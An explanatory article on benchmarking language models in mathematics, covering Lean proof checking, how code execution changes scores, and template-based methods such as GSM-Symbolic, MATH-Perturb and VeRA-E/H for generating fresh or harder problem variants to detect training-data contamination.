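
Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write a theorem and its proof, and software checks every step. The following example states and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
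```

The first three lines state that if a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n. The rest is the proof, which names k and m, uses k + m as n, and leaves the arithmetic to an automatic procedure called `omega`. On a benchmark, the benchmark author writes the statement and the model has to supply the proof. Lean can check a proof that the benchmark author could never have found, which is why researchers also use it for open problems.

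If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, barring a bug in Lean, but it may not be the statement the author had in mind. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation of a problem with subtraction can change its meaning. And if a theorem's conditions contradict each other, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion is.

Similar problems arise in writing formal specifications of what a program should do. *VeriContest* (2026) requires a specification to allow every correct program and no incorrect one, and *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) distinguishes a specification that Lean can parse from one that has the intended meaning. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of software proofs, accepts machine-checked evidence that one of its tasks is defective.

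An author who has no proof also can't be sure that one exists, so if every model fails, the statement may be very hard or it may be false. Lean can check only what someone has written in its language, which excludes proofs in ordinary prose and topics whose basic definitions nobody has formalised yet. Programs can't grade conceptual questions at all, such as why one explanation of a result is better than another, so these need a human or model judge.

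### What if the model can run code?

If a short program can compute the answer, a model that can run code may write that program itself. The lamp problem takes some thought to solve on paper, but a few lines of Python can solve it. A benchmark whose answers come from short programs might look difficult only because the models are tested without tools, while people increasingly use models that have them.

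This objection is strongest when the label is computed directly, because the answer program is then a complete solution. A checking program only tests a proposed answer. Someone who has the code that tests for rank 3 still has to find a matrix that passes, and someone using Lean still has to find the proof. Trying candidates one by one works only when there are few of them.

Four tests compare models with and without code. Pati and colleagues let models use a Python environment with constraint solvers for up to eight rounds. Balunović and colleagues allowed four runs of Python on each MathConstruct problem. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, built PyMath from competition problems for which a language model had judged Python useful but not sufficient. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, collected 100 research-level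 questions from mathematicians and required that the difficulty not come from computation alone.

| Test | Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathConstraint | GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| MathConstraint | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| MathConstraint | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| MathConstruct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| PyMath | GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% |
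| PyMath | o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| PyMath | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| Leipzig | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 90% |

On MathConstraint, where a solver produced the labels, using code raised the average score of six frontier models by 28 points. On PyMath, the average gain across seven models was 5.5 points. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it fits the objection that code helps models more when code also produced the labels.

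The Leipzig result is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had web search in both runs but ran at a higher effort setting in the run with code. Without code, it often used up its whole budget on repeated searches, and it left 16 of the 100 questions unanswered. Those unanswered questions could account for most of the 22-point gain. The organisers had found in earlier trials that older models generally did worse with code, because they tried brute force and ran out of time.

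One reply to the objection is that finding the right program is a form of reasoning. MathConstraint gives this some support. The solvers that produced its labels had handled every problem, yet GPT-5.5 with similar tools still missed 19% of them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly benefited from the tools. A model has to translate the English question into exact constraints, and do so efficiently. Cutting the allowance from eight rounds to four lowered some models' scores by up to 37 points. But this is a different skill from solving the problem by hand, so a test that allows code partly measures programming, and its scores aren't comparable with those from a test that doesn't.

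MathConstruct helps separate brute force from insight. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use brute force alone, it solved about 8% of the problems. When they encouraged it to solve small cases by brute force and then generalise, it solved 16.7%. They kept the problems that the second method solved because they considered spotting a pattern to be real reasoning. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) reports that o4-mini also ran small cases to look for patterns when solving programming contest problems, and recommends that benchmarks report ability with and without tools separately.

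Code can also hide a lack of understanding. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that models with Python sometimes tested many cases and presented the result as if they had proved it. Among correct solutions, a judge preferred the reasoning produced without code in 52.4% of comparisons. This average effect was small, but it grew with the number of times a model ran code.

The other reply is that some answers are hard to recover even with a computer. An author can instantly multiply two 300-digit primes and ask for the factors, but much of today's encryption relies on the belief that no ordinary computer can find them. That problem is too hard for a benchmark because every model would fail. With much smaller primes, a standard program can find the factors, and the problem is easy again. Standard software may also solve planted integrals, since SymPy can integrate as well as differentiate. Lai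 and colleagues measured the integrals' difficulty by how often language models solved them, which doesn't show how many a computer algebra system would fail to solve.

Open-ended construction problems hold up better. With code and web access, GPT-6 Astra's overall score on Zhang's exam rose from 91.9 to 143.2, where 100 means matching the references on average. Much of that gain came from problems where the reference was the output of a simple algorithm. On the 30 problems with a published record, Astra matched 29 records and beat none, and it may have looked some of them up online. Two other models with the same tools didn't beat any records either. A short program can check an answer to these problems, but nobody has a short program that finds the best answer.

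Ordinary contest problems fall in between. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) trained two small models to use Python and tested them on sets that included AIME 2025, HMMT and Apex. Their average scores rose by 14.0 and 14.8 points over the original models, though the extra training may account for some of the gain. Their answers also became shorter because a few lines of code replaced pages of arithmetic.

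## How does a fixed problem become a source of fresh versions, and what do they reveal?

A programmer can turn a fixed problem, called the seed, into a source of new ones by replacing its numbers and names with blanks and writing code that computes the answer for whatever fills them. The code can then produce any number of fresh versions that require the same computation as the seed but use different numbers, names or wording. A model that can solve the seed should usually solve the fresh versions too. If its score drops, one possible reason is that the seed was in its training data.

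### Templates written by hand

People wrote the first of these programs by hand. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, converted 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH into code, which later papers call Functional MATH. One seed problem asks for the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not next to each other when its letters are in random order. For any word of n letters with exactly two E's, the answer is (n − 2)/n, or 5/7 for SIXTEEN. The program makes up a new word, puts it into the question and returns the matching fraction. GPT-4 solved the original problem but only one of three new versions.

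A problem counted as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. On this measure, GPT-4's score fell from 26.0% to 10.8%, a relative loss of 58%, and other models lost up to 80%. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, which could only lower a model's result, because one mistake on a new version cancelled a correct original, and solving every new version earned no credit if the model had missed the original. The models also weren't prompted to write out their working, and Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompting to narrow the gap.

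Some of the new versions were also harder than their seeds, or faulty. One seed involves two spinners labelled with single digits. Its published code can produce labels of up to five digits, which the solver has to multiply in pairs. It can also add labels to a spinner that the question still describes as having four sections. GPT-4 replied "no solution" to all three versions, and Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its correct answer to the original had been spurious. The harder arithmetic and faulty wording explain these replies at least as well.

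In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did the same for grade-school problems and took more care to keep the difficulty constant. They wrote templates for 100 GSM8K problems, kept the numbers close to the original ranges, and added conditions such as divisibility so that answers stayed whole. Each template produced 50 problems, giving 50 parallel tests of 100 problems. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was on the high side of its scores on the new sets. For GPT-4o the difference was negligible. Changing only the names in a problem affected scores less than changing the numbers.

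The paper also treats the variation between sets as evidence of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But chance alone can produce a spread that large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

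Neither test had a clear way to separate a change of numbers from a change of method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) was designed to separate them. Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and edited each one twice. The simple edit left the original method usable, and the hard edit made it fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones.

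One hard edit starts from a seed problem about ten people at a round table, which asks for the probability that three people chosen at random sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. The edited problem chooses the three in order and requires the second person to sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle seat must now be chosen second, which has a one in three chance, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited problem wrong in half of 20 trials. In about a third of those failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

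MATH-Perturb also contains a clear example of a model benefiting from familiarity with the original problems. MATH comes with a training set that developers may freely use, and 164 of the 279 seeds are from it. An older model, MetaMath-13B, solved 32.3% of those seeds but only 5.2% of the seeds from the test set. After simple edits, that advantage disappeared, and the model solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems. Most newer models lost little accuracy from simple edits, and Huang and colleagues note that they did not see the huge gaps found in Functional MATH.

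In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model on test problems. They collected 522 problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, and wrote scripts that vary 100 of them. After training on the original problems, the model's score on the originals rose from 23% to 80%, but its score on the varied problems rose only from 12% to 33%. For 63 of the 100 problems, the script changes only names and wording, so the answer stays the same, and a model that had memorised answers by topic would still have got many of those right. The model's learning was evidently tied to the original text.

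Writing such templates by hand is slow because the programmer has to understand a solution well enough to say which numbers may change, over what range, and how the answer depends on them. Fewer people can do this for harder problems. Seven people did most of the coding for Functional MATH and covered 41.2% of its source, starting with the problems that current models could already solve. GSM-Symbolic covers 100 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Gulati and colleagues left out problems with no constants to change and problems whose solutions did not generalise.

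Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a model to write new versions of 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, has five versions of each problem. Four only rename the variables. For the fifth, OpenAI's o3 breaks the official solution into steps, changes the objects the solution starts from, carries the change through each step, and writes a new question to fit the new conclusion. The plan of the proof is supposed to stay the same. o3 solved 51.5% of the originals, 46.8% when the variables had nonsense names, and 38.6% of the rewritten problems.

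In PutnamGAP, o3 writes each new version of a problem, and five separate calls to o3 have to accept it twice in a row. No program computes the answers. A rewrite that keeps the same solution plan can require much harder algebra. One 1938 problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy, and the answer is 2√5/5. The rewritten version requires finding the root of a cubic equation.

To check how common this was, Hao and colleagues showed another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, each original problem and its rewrite with their solutions, without revealing which was which. It judged the rewrite harder in 487 pairs, easier in 27 and equally hard in 537. The 18 models in the study scored an average of 10.0 points lower on the rewrites across all pairs, but only 3.4 points lower on the pairs it judged equally hard. Much of the drop may therefore come from added difficulty rather than a failure to transfer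 a method.

### How VeRA-E builds a specification

Cheng and colleagues also have a language model do the writing, but they make it write code that computes the answers. They call this model the teacher, and in the main experiment it is GPT-5. VeRA-E is the part of their method that produces fresh versions, while a separate part produces harder ones. For each seed, the teacher writes a specification with three components:

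- a template T, which is the question with blanks in it;
- a generator G, which draws values for the blanks;
- an answer program V, which checks that the values are valid and computes the answer.

Problem 10 of the second AIME paper of 2024 is an example. The circle through the corners of a triangle ABC has centre O and radius R = 13. The circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides has centre I and radius r = 6. The lines IA and OI are perpendicular. The task is to find AB × AC.

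The answer depends only on R and r. Euler's theorem gives OI² = R(R − 2r). Triangle AIO has a right angle at I and hypotenuse OA = R, so IA² = R² − OI² = 2Rr. In any triangle, AB × AC = IA² + 4Rr, so here AB × AC = 6Rr = 468.

T is therefore the same question with R and r left blank, G draws two radii, and V returns 6Rr. V must also reject impossible inputs. The inner circle can't have more than half the radius of the outer one, so no triangle has R = 10 and r = 6, though the formula would still return 360. With R = 14 and r = 5, the triangle exists and the answer is 420. T can include several wordings and languages, and one version in the paper is in Spanish, with R = 89 and r = 22.

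The pipeline builds and checks a specification in six steps.

1. The teacher reads the seed and proposes T, G and V.
2. The pipeline runs V on the seed's own values. V has to accept them and return the seed's known answer.
3. G draws new values, five sets per proposal. V runs on each set and returns a validity flag and an answer.
4. T turns each valid set of values into a question.
5. A language model reads the questions and rejects any that are ungrammatical, contradictory or ambiguous.
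6. The teacher receives the failures as feedback and tries again. The process stops after five accepted versions or 20 proposals.

The second step checks the program against an answer that people have already established, but only at one point. In the triangle problem, a program that returned 36R would also give 468 when R is 13, but it would be wrong for almost every other triangle. None of the later automatic checks compares the computed answer with an independent solution. Experts therefore also audited the competition-level versions, and Cheng and colleagues report that the experts accepted all 220.

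The automatic process covered far more of its source problems than the hand-written tests had. It produced specifications for all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. On Beyond-AIME, a set of 100 harder problems in a similar style, the first proposal worked for 63 seeds, and repeated attempts raised that to 89. For the remaining 11, the pipeline restated each seed and marked it as a restatement.

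The GSM8K specifications cost about $100 in total, or 8 cents per seed. The AIME specifications cost about $3,000 for 270 seeds, or $11 each. Once a specification is written, an ordinary processor can generate a new version in a few milliseconds without a language model. If a tester draws 1,000 versions from an $11 specification, each costs about a cent.

Checking the program instead of its individual answers saves work. If V is correct for every valid input, and T always states the question that V answers, then every future version has the right label. Someone who labels problems by hand, or by a vote among models, has to start again with each new problem. But if V mishandles one kind of input, every version with that kind of input gets a wrong label, and drawing more versions doesn't reveal the fault.

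### What happened to the scores

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models on the seeds and on fresh versions, with five attempts at each problem. They used two versions of each GSM8K and AIME seed and one version of each Beyond-AIME seed. The table gives the average score across the models, with a 95% interval for the change.

| Source | Seeds | Fresh versions | Score on seeds | Score on fresh versions | Change in points | Models that fell |
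|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2,638 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 (−0.9 to +1.6) | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 (−3.0 to +0.9) | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 60 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 (−9.8 to −4.3) | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 60 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 (−17.0 to −11.4) | 16 of 16 |

Only the AIME scores clearly fell, and scores on the older exam fell twice as far. Cheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to familiarity. AIME problems are hard and widely copied online, so a model gains a lot from having seen them. GSM8K is just as widely copied, but strong models can solve its grade-school problems whether or not they have seen them. Beyond-AIME is hard but much less widely used, so few models should have that advantage on it.

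GSM8K and Beyond-AIME serve as controls, because their scores should also have fallen if the rewriting process damaged questions in general. Beyond-AIME is the more useful of the two, since a grade-school problem usually stays easy after its numbers change. The models lost 13.2 points more on AIME 2024 than on Beyond-AIME. The 11 restated seeds in Beyond-AIME could not have masked a large drop, because assigning the whole change to the other 89 gives a loss of only about 1.2 points.

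Kimi K2 Thinking was the only model whose GSM8K score fell, from 95.0% to 86.6%. Its results were also erratic elsewhere in the study. Without it, GSM8K scores rise by 0.9 points on average, Beyond-AIME scores fall by 0.4, and the two AIME results hardly change.

The slight rise on GSM8K may mean that rewriting removes some flawed problems. Cheng and colleagues assume that a problem two strong models both miss is probably badly worded or has a wrong label. In a separate test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every GSM8K seed and one fresh version of it. Both models missed the same 28 seeds (2.12%), but only 10 fresh versions (0.76%) were missed by both.

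It is unclear how rewriting would repair a wrong label, since V must reproduce the seed's recorded answer even if that answer is wrong. The teacher may have reworded such questions until they fitted their answers. GPT-5 was both the teacher and one of the two models tested, so it may have written questions that it can easily interpret. That can't fully explain the higher scores, because Gemini's score also rose, from 97.12% to 98.56%. Unless someone reads the 28 seeds and their new versions, the test is only indirect evidence that the questions improved.

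GPT-5's role as teacher could also have distorted the AIME results. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the construction with two other teachers.

| Teacher | Fall on AIME 2024 | Fall on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.1 points | 6.3 points |

The difference between the years is therefore not specific to one model's writing. It could still come from the exams, since all three teachers started from the same 30 problems per year.

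Fresh versions also changed the ranking of the models. GLM-4.6 tied for fourth place on the AIME 2024 seeds, with 90.7%, but came twelfth on the fresh versions, with 71.7%. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference in performance, because the models in the middle had similar scores. Fourth place on the fresh versions required 75.3%, which is 11 more correct answers out of 300 than GLM-4.6 gave.

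MiniMax M2 is a much clearer case. It fell from 84.7% to 55.7% on AIME 2024, twice the average loss, and from 76.7% to 57.0% on AIME 2025, the largest loss in the group. But it lost only 2.4 points on Beyond-AIME and gained slightly on GSM8K. A model that was just bad at following altered questions should have done worse on those two benchmarks too. MiniMax M2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly tied on the original AIME 2024, at 84.7% and 84.0%, but Claude led by 18 points on fresh versions.

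### Familiarity or extra work?

Two failures that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail show how hard it can be to tell familiarity from difficulty. In the first, the seed problem is to count the ways to place white and black chips on a 5 × 5 grid. Each cell holds at most one chip, all chips in the same row or column must match, and no further chip can be added without breaking these rules. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking found the correct answer, 902.

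The fresh version has a 1 × 2 grid, four red chips and three purple ones. Both cells are in the same row, so they must both be red or both be purple, and the answer is 2. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking answered 5. That would be correct for a 2 × 2 grid with the same chips, where one placement is all red, four have a single chip of each colour in opposite corners, and three purple chips are too few to fill the grid. The model had solved the problem for a square grid like the seed's. Since the fresh version is far easier than the seed, added difficulty can't explain the mistake.

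The second failure is more ambiguous. In the seed problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random. The task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red, write it as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and submit m + n. Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave 371. The fresh version has a 12-sided polygon and different colours. Its answer is 2,595, but Gemini 3 Pro gave 2,685.

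The obvious method is to count the colourings with no blue corners, then one, then two, and so on. If more than half of the corners are blue, there aren't enough red places for them, so the octagon needs cases up to four blue corners and the 12-gon up to six. Cheng and colleagues report that the model handled the cases up to four correctly and failed at five. They interpret this as the model reusing the seed's solution beyond the range where it works.

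But most of the octagon's cases require no real work. Three blue corners form six ordered pairs, and only one rotation carries the first corner of a pair onto the second, so at most six rotations carry any blue corner onto a blue place. An octagon has seven rotations that move the corners and a 12-gon has eleven, so at least one rotation carries no blue corner onto a blue place. The same argument covers fewer blue corners, so the difficult cases begin at four.

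| Blue corners | Octagon colourings that work | 12-gon colourings that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | all 93 | all 299 |
| 4 | 22 of 70 | 447 of 495 |
| 5 | none | 276 of 792 |
| 6 | none | 72 of 924 |
| 7 or more | none | none |

The octagon has one difficult case, which is relatively simple because four blue corners have to move exactly onto the four red places. The 12-gon has three difficult cases. The one with six blue corners works the same way, but with four or five, some red places stay unused, so the solver needs a different count. A program that tries every colouring has to check only 4,096 instead of 256, but the problem is harder for a person or model working on paper.

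Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have failed even if it had never seen the octagon problem. "The same underlying computation" describes the answer program, which runs the same code on both inputs. A solver without code may need more work for one input than for the other.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how much the versions changed the problems from each AIME year. Their score, which averages the relative change in the numbers and the change in the text, was 0.28 for AIME 2024 and 0.30 for AIME 2025. They acknowledge that it doesn't measure difficulty. For example, going from 8 corners to 12 adds work and counts as a numerical change of 0.5, while going from five rows to one removes work but counts as 0.8.

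The Beyond-AIME control is a better answer to the objection. Its seeds went through the same process, and changing the numbers in contest problems of that level can also create more cases to work through. On AIME 2024, the models lost about 17% of their original score. The same proportional loss on Beyond-AIME would have been almost 10 points, but the models lost 1 point.

That comparison has a weakness, though, because random changes in difficulty affect high scores differently from middling ones. If nearly every model solves a seed, an easier version can't raise the score much, but a harder version can lower it a lot. On Beyond-AIME, where the models failed about 42% of the time, easier versions can offset harder ones. AIME scores could therefore fall while Beyond-AIME scores stayed level, even if the changes in difficulty were equally large on both and no model had seen any of the problems.

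The three competition sources fall in the order this explanation predicts, with losses of 1, 7 and 14 points for seed scores of 58%, 79% and 84%. But the loss grows more between the two AIME years than the explanation can account for. A straight line through the Beyond-AIME and AIME 2025 results would put the loss on AIME 2024 at about 9 points instead of 14. GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting also had similar seed scores for the two years, 92.0% for 2024 and 88.7% for 2025, yet it lost 16.7 points on one year and only 0.3 on the other.

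The main reason for caution is the small number of problems. The remaining 5 points amount to about three of the 60 fresh versions, so a few 2024 seeds like the octagon could account for them. Cheng and colleagues calculated the 95% intervals from the differences between models, so the intervals reflect how consistent the models were but not how much the result depends on these 30 problems. A fall in all 16 models is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an unexpectedly hard version affects every model at once.

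Evidence from outside the experiment makes familiarity a more likely explanation. The MathArena comparison, which adjusted for human results without rewriting any problems, found that most models scored 10 to 20 points too high on AIME 2024 relative to AIME 2025. VeRA-E supports a similar conclusion, since the models scored 5 points higher on the 2024 seeds than on the 2025 seeds, but about 2 points lower on the 2024 fresh versions. The experiments with MetaMath-13B and Putnam-AXIOM confirm that training on particular problems can produce this kind of gap. Familiarity probably explains a good part of the fall on AIME 2024, but the 14 points don't measure familiarity alone, because an unknown share of them comes from the extra work in the new versions.

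A check like the one for PutnamGAP would help separate the two. A judge who didn't know which problem was the seed could sort the pairs by difficulty, and the fall in scores on equally difficult pairs would be a cleaner estimate. With only 60 versions per year, mathematicians could do the sorting themselves.

Cheng and colleagues propose, but have not run, a more direct test that would apply VeRA-E to an older set of problems and to a set published after every model's training cutoff. AIME 2026 would suit these 16 models because all of them came out before the exam. If familiarity causes the fall, scores on AIME 2026 should stay about level when fresh versions replace the seeds. If they fall by several points there too, the new numbers must be making the problems harder.

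## How is a problem made harder while a program still computes its answer?

VeRA-H, the part of Cheng and colleagues' method that produces harder problems, changes the seed's computation, whereas fresh versions keep it. The teacher starts from the seed and its known answer and designs a different problem. The old answer program can't compute the new problem's answer, so the teacher writes a new specification, with its own template, generator and answer program.

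### Four kinds of change

One way to harden a problem is to tighten its constraints. With six lamps instead of five, the ring of red, green and blue lamps has 66 colourings in which no neighbours match. Adding a rule that opposite lamps may not match either reduces the count to 42, and the program needs one more test inside its search to apply it.

A person needs a new idea, because joining the ends of a row doesn't account for opposite lamps. Number the lamps 1 to 6. Each odd lamp has two even lamps beside it and the third opposite, so no colour can appear in both groups. If the odd lamps share one colour (3 ways), each even lamp can take either of the other two, which gives 3 × 8 = 24 colourings. If the odd lamps use exactly two colours (18 ways), the even lamps must all take the third, for 18 more.

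An extra constraint can also make a problem easier. If exactly one of the six lamps must be red, the other five have to alternate between green and blue, and the answer is 6 × 2 = 12.

The second kind of change adds intermediate quantities that the solver must work out before reaching the answer. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with a simple arithmetic problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. In the harder version, she also buys apples. If she spends $6 on apples at $2 each, for instance, the solver must first find that she buys 3, and the program computes her total as 5 − 2 + 6/2 = 6.

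The third kind keeps the same question and searches for harder inputs. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of program-generated problems, includes the problem of finding the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For this pair it takes three divisions and gives 329. The numbers 17,711 and 10,946 are of similar size but need 20 divisions. A generator could look for such pairs without any change to the answer program. Of the four kinds, this one is closest to a fresh version.

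The fourth kind replaces a special condition with a general one. If two sides of a triangle are 3 and 4 and the angle between them is 90°, Pythagoras's theorem gives 5 for the third side. If the angle θ can take any value, the solver needs the law of cosines, which gives √(9 + 16 − 24 cos θ), or √13 at 60°. Cheng and colleagues' main worked example makes the same change to a competition problem.

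### The triangle problem

The starting problem is an AIME problem about triangle ABC, whose circumcircle has centre O and radius R = 13 and whose incircle has centre I and radius r = 6. Because IA and OI are perpendicular, AB × AC = 6Rr = 468.

That answer rests on an identity that holds in every triangle. Write a, b and c for the sides opposite A, B and C, so that AB × AC = bc. Two standard formulas are:

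IA² = bc(b + c − a) / (a + b + c)

4Rr = 2abc / (a + b + c)

When they are added together, the top line becomes bc(a + b + c) and the bottom cancels, leaving

AB × AC = IA² + 4Rr

The right angle matters only for finding IA. Together with Euler's theorem, OI² = R(R − 2r), it gives IA² = 2Rr.

The hardened version replaces the right angle with an angle θ at I. Pythagoras's theorem no longer applies to triangle AIO, but the law of cosines does:

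R² = IA² + OI² − 2 × IA × OI × cos θ

Since R² − OI² = 2Rr, this rearranges to a quadratic equation for IA:

IA² − (2 × OI × cos θ) × IA − 2Rr = 0

With R = 15, r = 5 and θ = 60°, Euler's theorem gives OI² = 15 × 5 = 75, so OI = 5√3. The equation becomes IA² − 5√3 × IA − 150 = 0. Its roots are 10√3 and −5√3, and a length must be positive, so IA = 10√3 and IA² = 300. The answer is 300 + 4 × 15 × 5 = 600.

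An answer program for the whole family takes only a few lines:

```
def answer(R, r, theta):        # theta is the angle AIO
    if r <= 0 or R <= 2*r or not 0 < theta < 180:
        return "invalid"
    d = sqrt(R * (R - 2*r))     # the distance OI
    k = d * cos(theta)          # cosine of an angle in degrees
    IA = k + sqrt(k*k + 2*R*r)
    return IA*IA + 4*R*r
```

The new formula also requires the validity test to exclude R = 2r. In that case the triangle is equilateral and the two centres coincide, so there is no line OI and no angle to measure. For any larger R, by a theorem of Poncelet, every point on the outer circle is a corner of some triangle that fits both circles. The generator can therefore use any angle θ.

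How much harder the new problem is depends on how the solver approached the old one. Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME II Problems/Problem 10* collects ten solutions to the seed, and seven of them use the same shortcut. Let D be the point where line AI meets the outer circle again. In the seed, OI runs from the circle's centre at right angles to the chord AD, so I is the midpoint of AD. When the angle is 60°, IA is 10√3 and ID is 5√3, so I is not the midpoint and all seven solutions fail.

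Most of the solution in LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2024 AIME II Problem 10* still works when the right angle is changed to 60°. The solution uses the right angle only in its first step, to find IA. It then works out angle A from r and IA, and gets AB × AC from the triangle's area. For someone who solved the seed this way, the hardened problem only replaces Pythagoras's theorem with a quadratic equation in the first step.

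### How wording can break the label

The program measures θ at I, inside triangle AIO, and Cheng and colleagues note this convention with their example. Suppose the template instead gives "the angle between IA and OI" as 60°. Lines that cross at 60° also form 120° angles, so the phrase could mean that the angle inside the triangle is either 60° or 120°. A reader who treats IA and OI as arrows, from I to A and from O to I, will take the angle between the arrows to be 60°, which makes the angle inside the triangle 120°.

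When the angle at I is 120°, the cosine changes sign and the equation becomes IA² + 5√3 × IA − 150 = 0. The positive root is now 5√3, so IA² = 75 and the answer is 375.

| Angle AIO | R | r | OI² | IA² | 4Rr | AB × AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (seed) | 13 | 6 | 13 | 156 | 312 | 468 |
| 60° | 15 | 5 | 75 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 120° | 15 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 300 | 375 |

Both triangles exist, the first with sides of about 16.6, 20.5 and 29.2, and the second with sides of about 12.6, 28.3 and 29.9. A solver couldn't tell from the numbers that one reading is wrong. The program would always return 600, so a grader would mark 375 as an error. Writing "angle AIO is 60°" removes the ambiguity.

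The seed didn't have this ambiguity, because two perpendicular lines make the same angle on every side. This also limits how well the seed can test the new program. With R = 13, r = 6 and θ = 90°, the program correctly returns the known answer, 468, but a program with the wrong sign in front of the cosine would too, because the cosine of 90° is zero. Hardening can therefore introduce an ambiguity that checking against the seed's answer cannot reveal. Experts who audited Cheng and colleagues' hardened problems found templates with two readings.

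### The construction loop

The pipeline hardens problems in much the same loop it uses to create new ones. The teacher proposes a specification, the pipeline runs the code, and a language model checks the wording of the resulting questions. The pipeline reports any failures to the teacher, and the loop repeats until the seed has five accepted candidates or the teacher has made 20 proposals.

For a hardened version, the teacher must also change at least one condition of the seed and explain why the new family is harder. The loop also adds an answer check, in which a judge model must pick out the computed answer from among deliberately wrong ones.

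Proposals can change the same seed in different ways. One might replace the right angle in the triangle problem, and another might keep the right angle but ask for a different quantity. The candidates for one seed can therefore come from several answer programs, each with its own possible faults, whereas all fresh versions of a seed can share a single program.

The loop has no equivalent of the strictest check on fresh versions, which requires the answer program to reproduce the seed's known answer. A hardened problem is a new task, so it generally has no known answer to compare with. When a general condition replaces a special one, as in the triangle problem, the seed is still a special case and can serve as a partial test. When the teacher adds a purchase to the apples problem, setting that purchase to zero would recover the seed and allow the same kind of test. But if the teacher changes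 what the question asks for, the seed's answer can't be used to test the program.

No step measures whether an accepted problem is harder than its seed, either. Cheng and colleagues instruct the teacher to write problems that require a more advanced approach and can't be solved by guessing, but the automatic checks cover only the code, the wording and the answer. A problem like the one with a single red lamp could pass all of them.

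### How H Pro picks one problem per seed

VeRA-H Pro adds a selection step. The pipeline generates a separate pool of hardened candidates for each seed and puts them through the same checks. A judge model then compares the candidates for each seed and keeps the one it rates hardest, so testers can compare a model's results on each seed with its results on the hardened version. The judge's choice doesn't affect the labels, because the answer program has already computed them.

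H Pro now uses a separate pool, whereas the version of the paper published in February 2026 described it as choosing from the existing VeRA-H problems. If both sets came from one pool, any gap between their scores would reflect the judge's selection. With two pools, some of the gap may arise because the teacher happened to write harder problems the second time. Comparing each chosen problem with the rejected ones from its own pool would be a cleaner test of the judge.

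If testers pick problems that certain models got wrong, those models' scores will be low partly because of how the problems were chosen, including on problems they missed through bad luck. Using a judge's opinion of difficulty, as H Pro does, avoids this because the judge doesn't see the tested models' results. But that opinion may be a poor guide, since a problem can look hard and still be solvable by a routine method.

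An illustration in the February version suggests how this could happen. It shows three hardened triangle problems, including the one with R = 15, r = 5 and θ = 60°. The one marked as the hardest has R = 38, r = 10 and θ = 75°, and its answer is 2,755.94. It has messier numbers and an answer that isn't whole, but both problems use the same quadratic equation, so anyone who can solve the first already knows how to solve the second. The ranking instructions tell the judge to consider complexity, the number of steps, tricky reasoning and boundary cases, so a longer calculation counts towards a higher difficulty ranking.

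### More calculation or more insight?

A change to the seed adds calculation if a patient solver who makes no mistakes and has a full solution to the seed could finish the hardened problem by following the same method for longer. It adds a need for insight if that method no longer works and the solver has to find a new idea.

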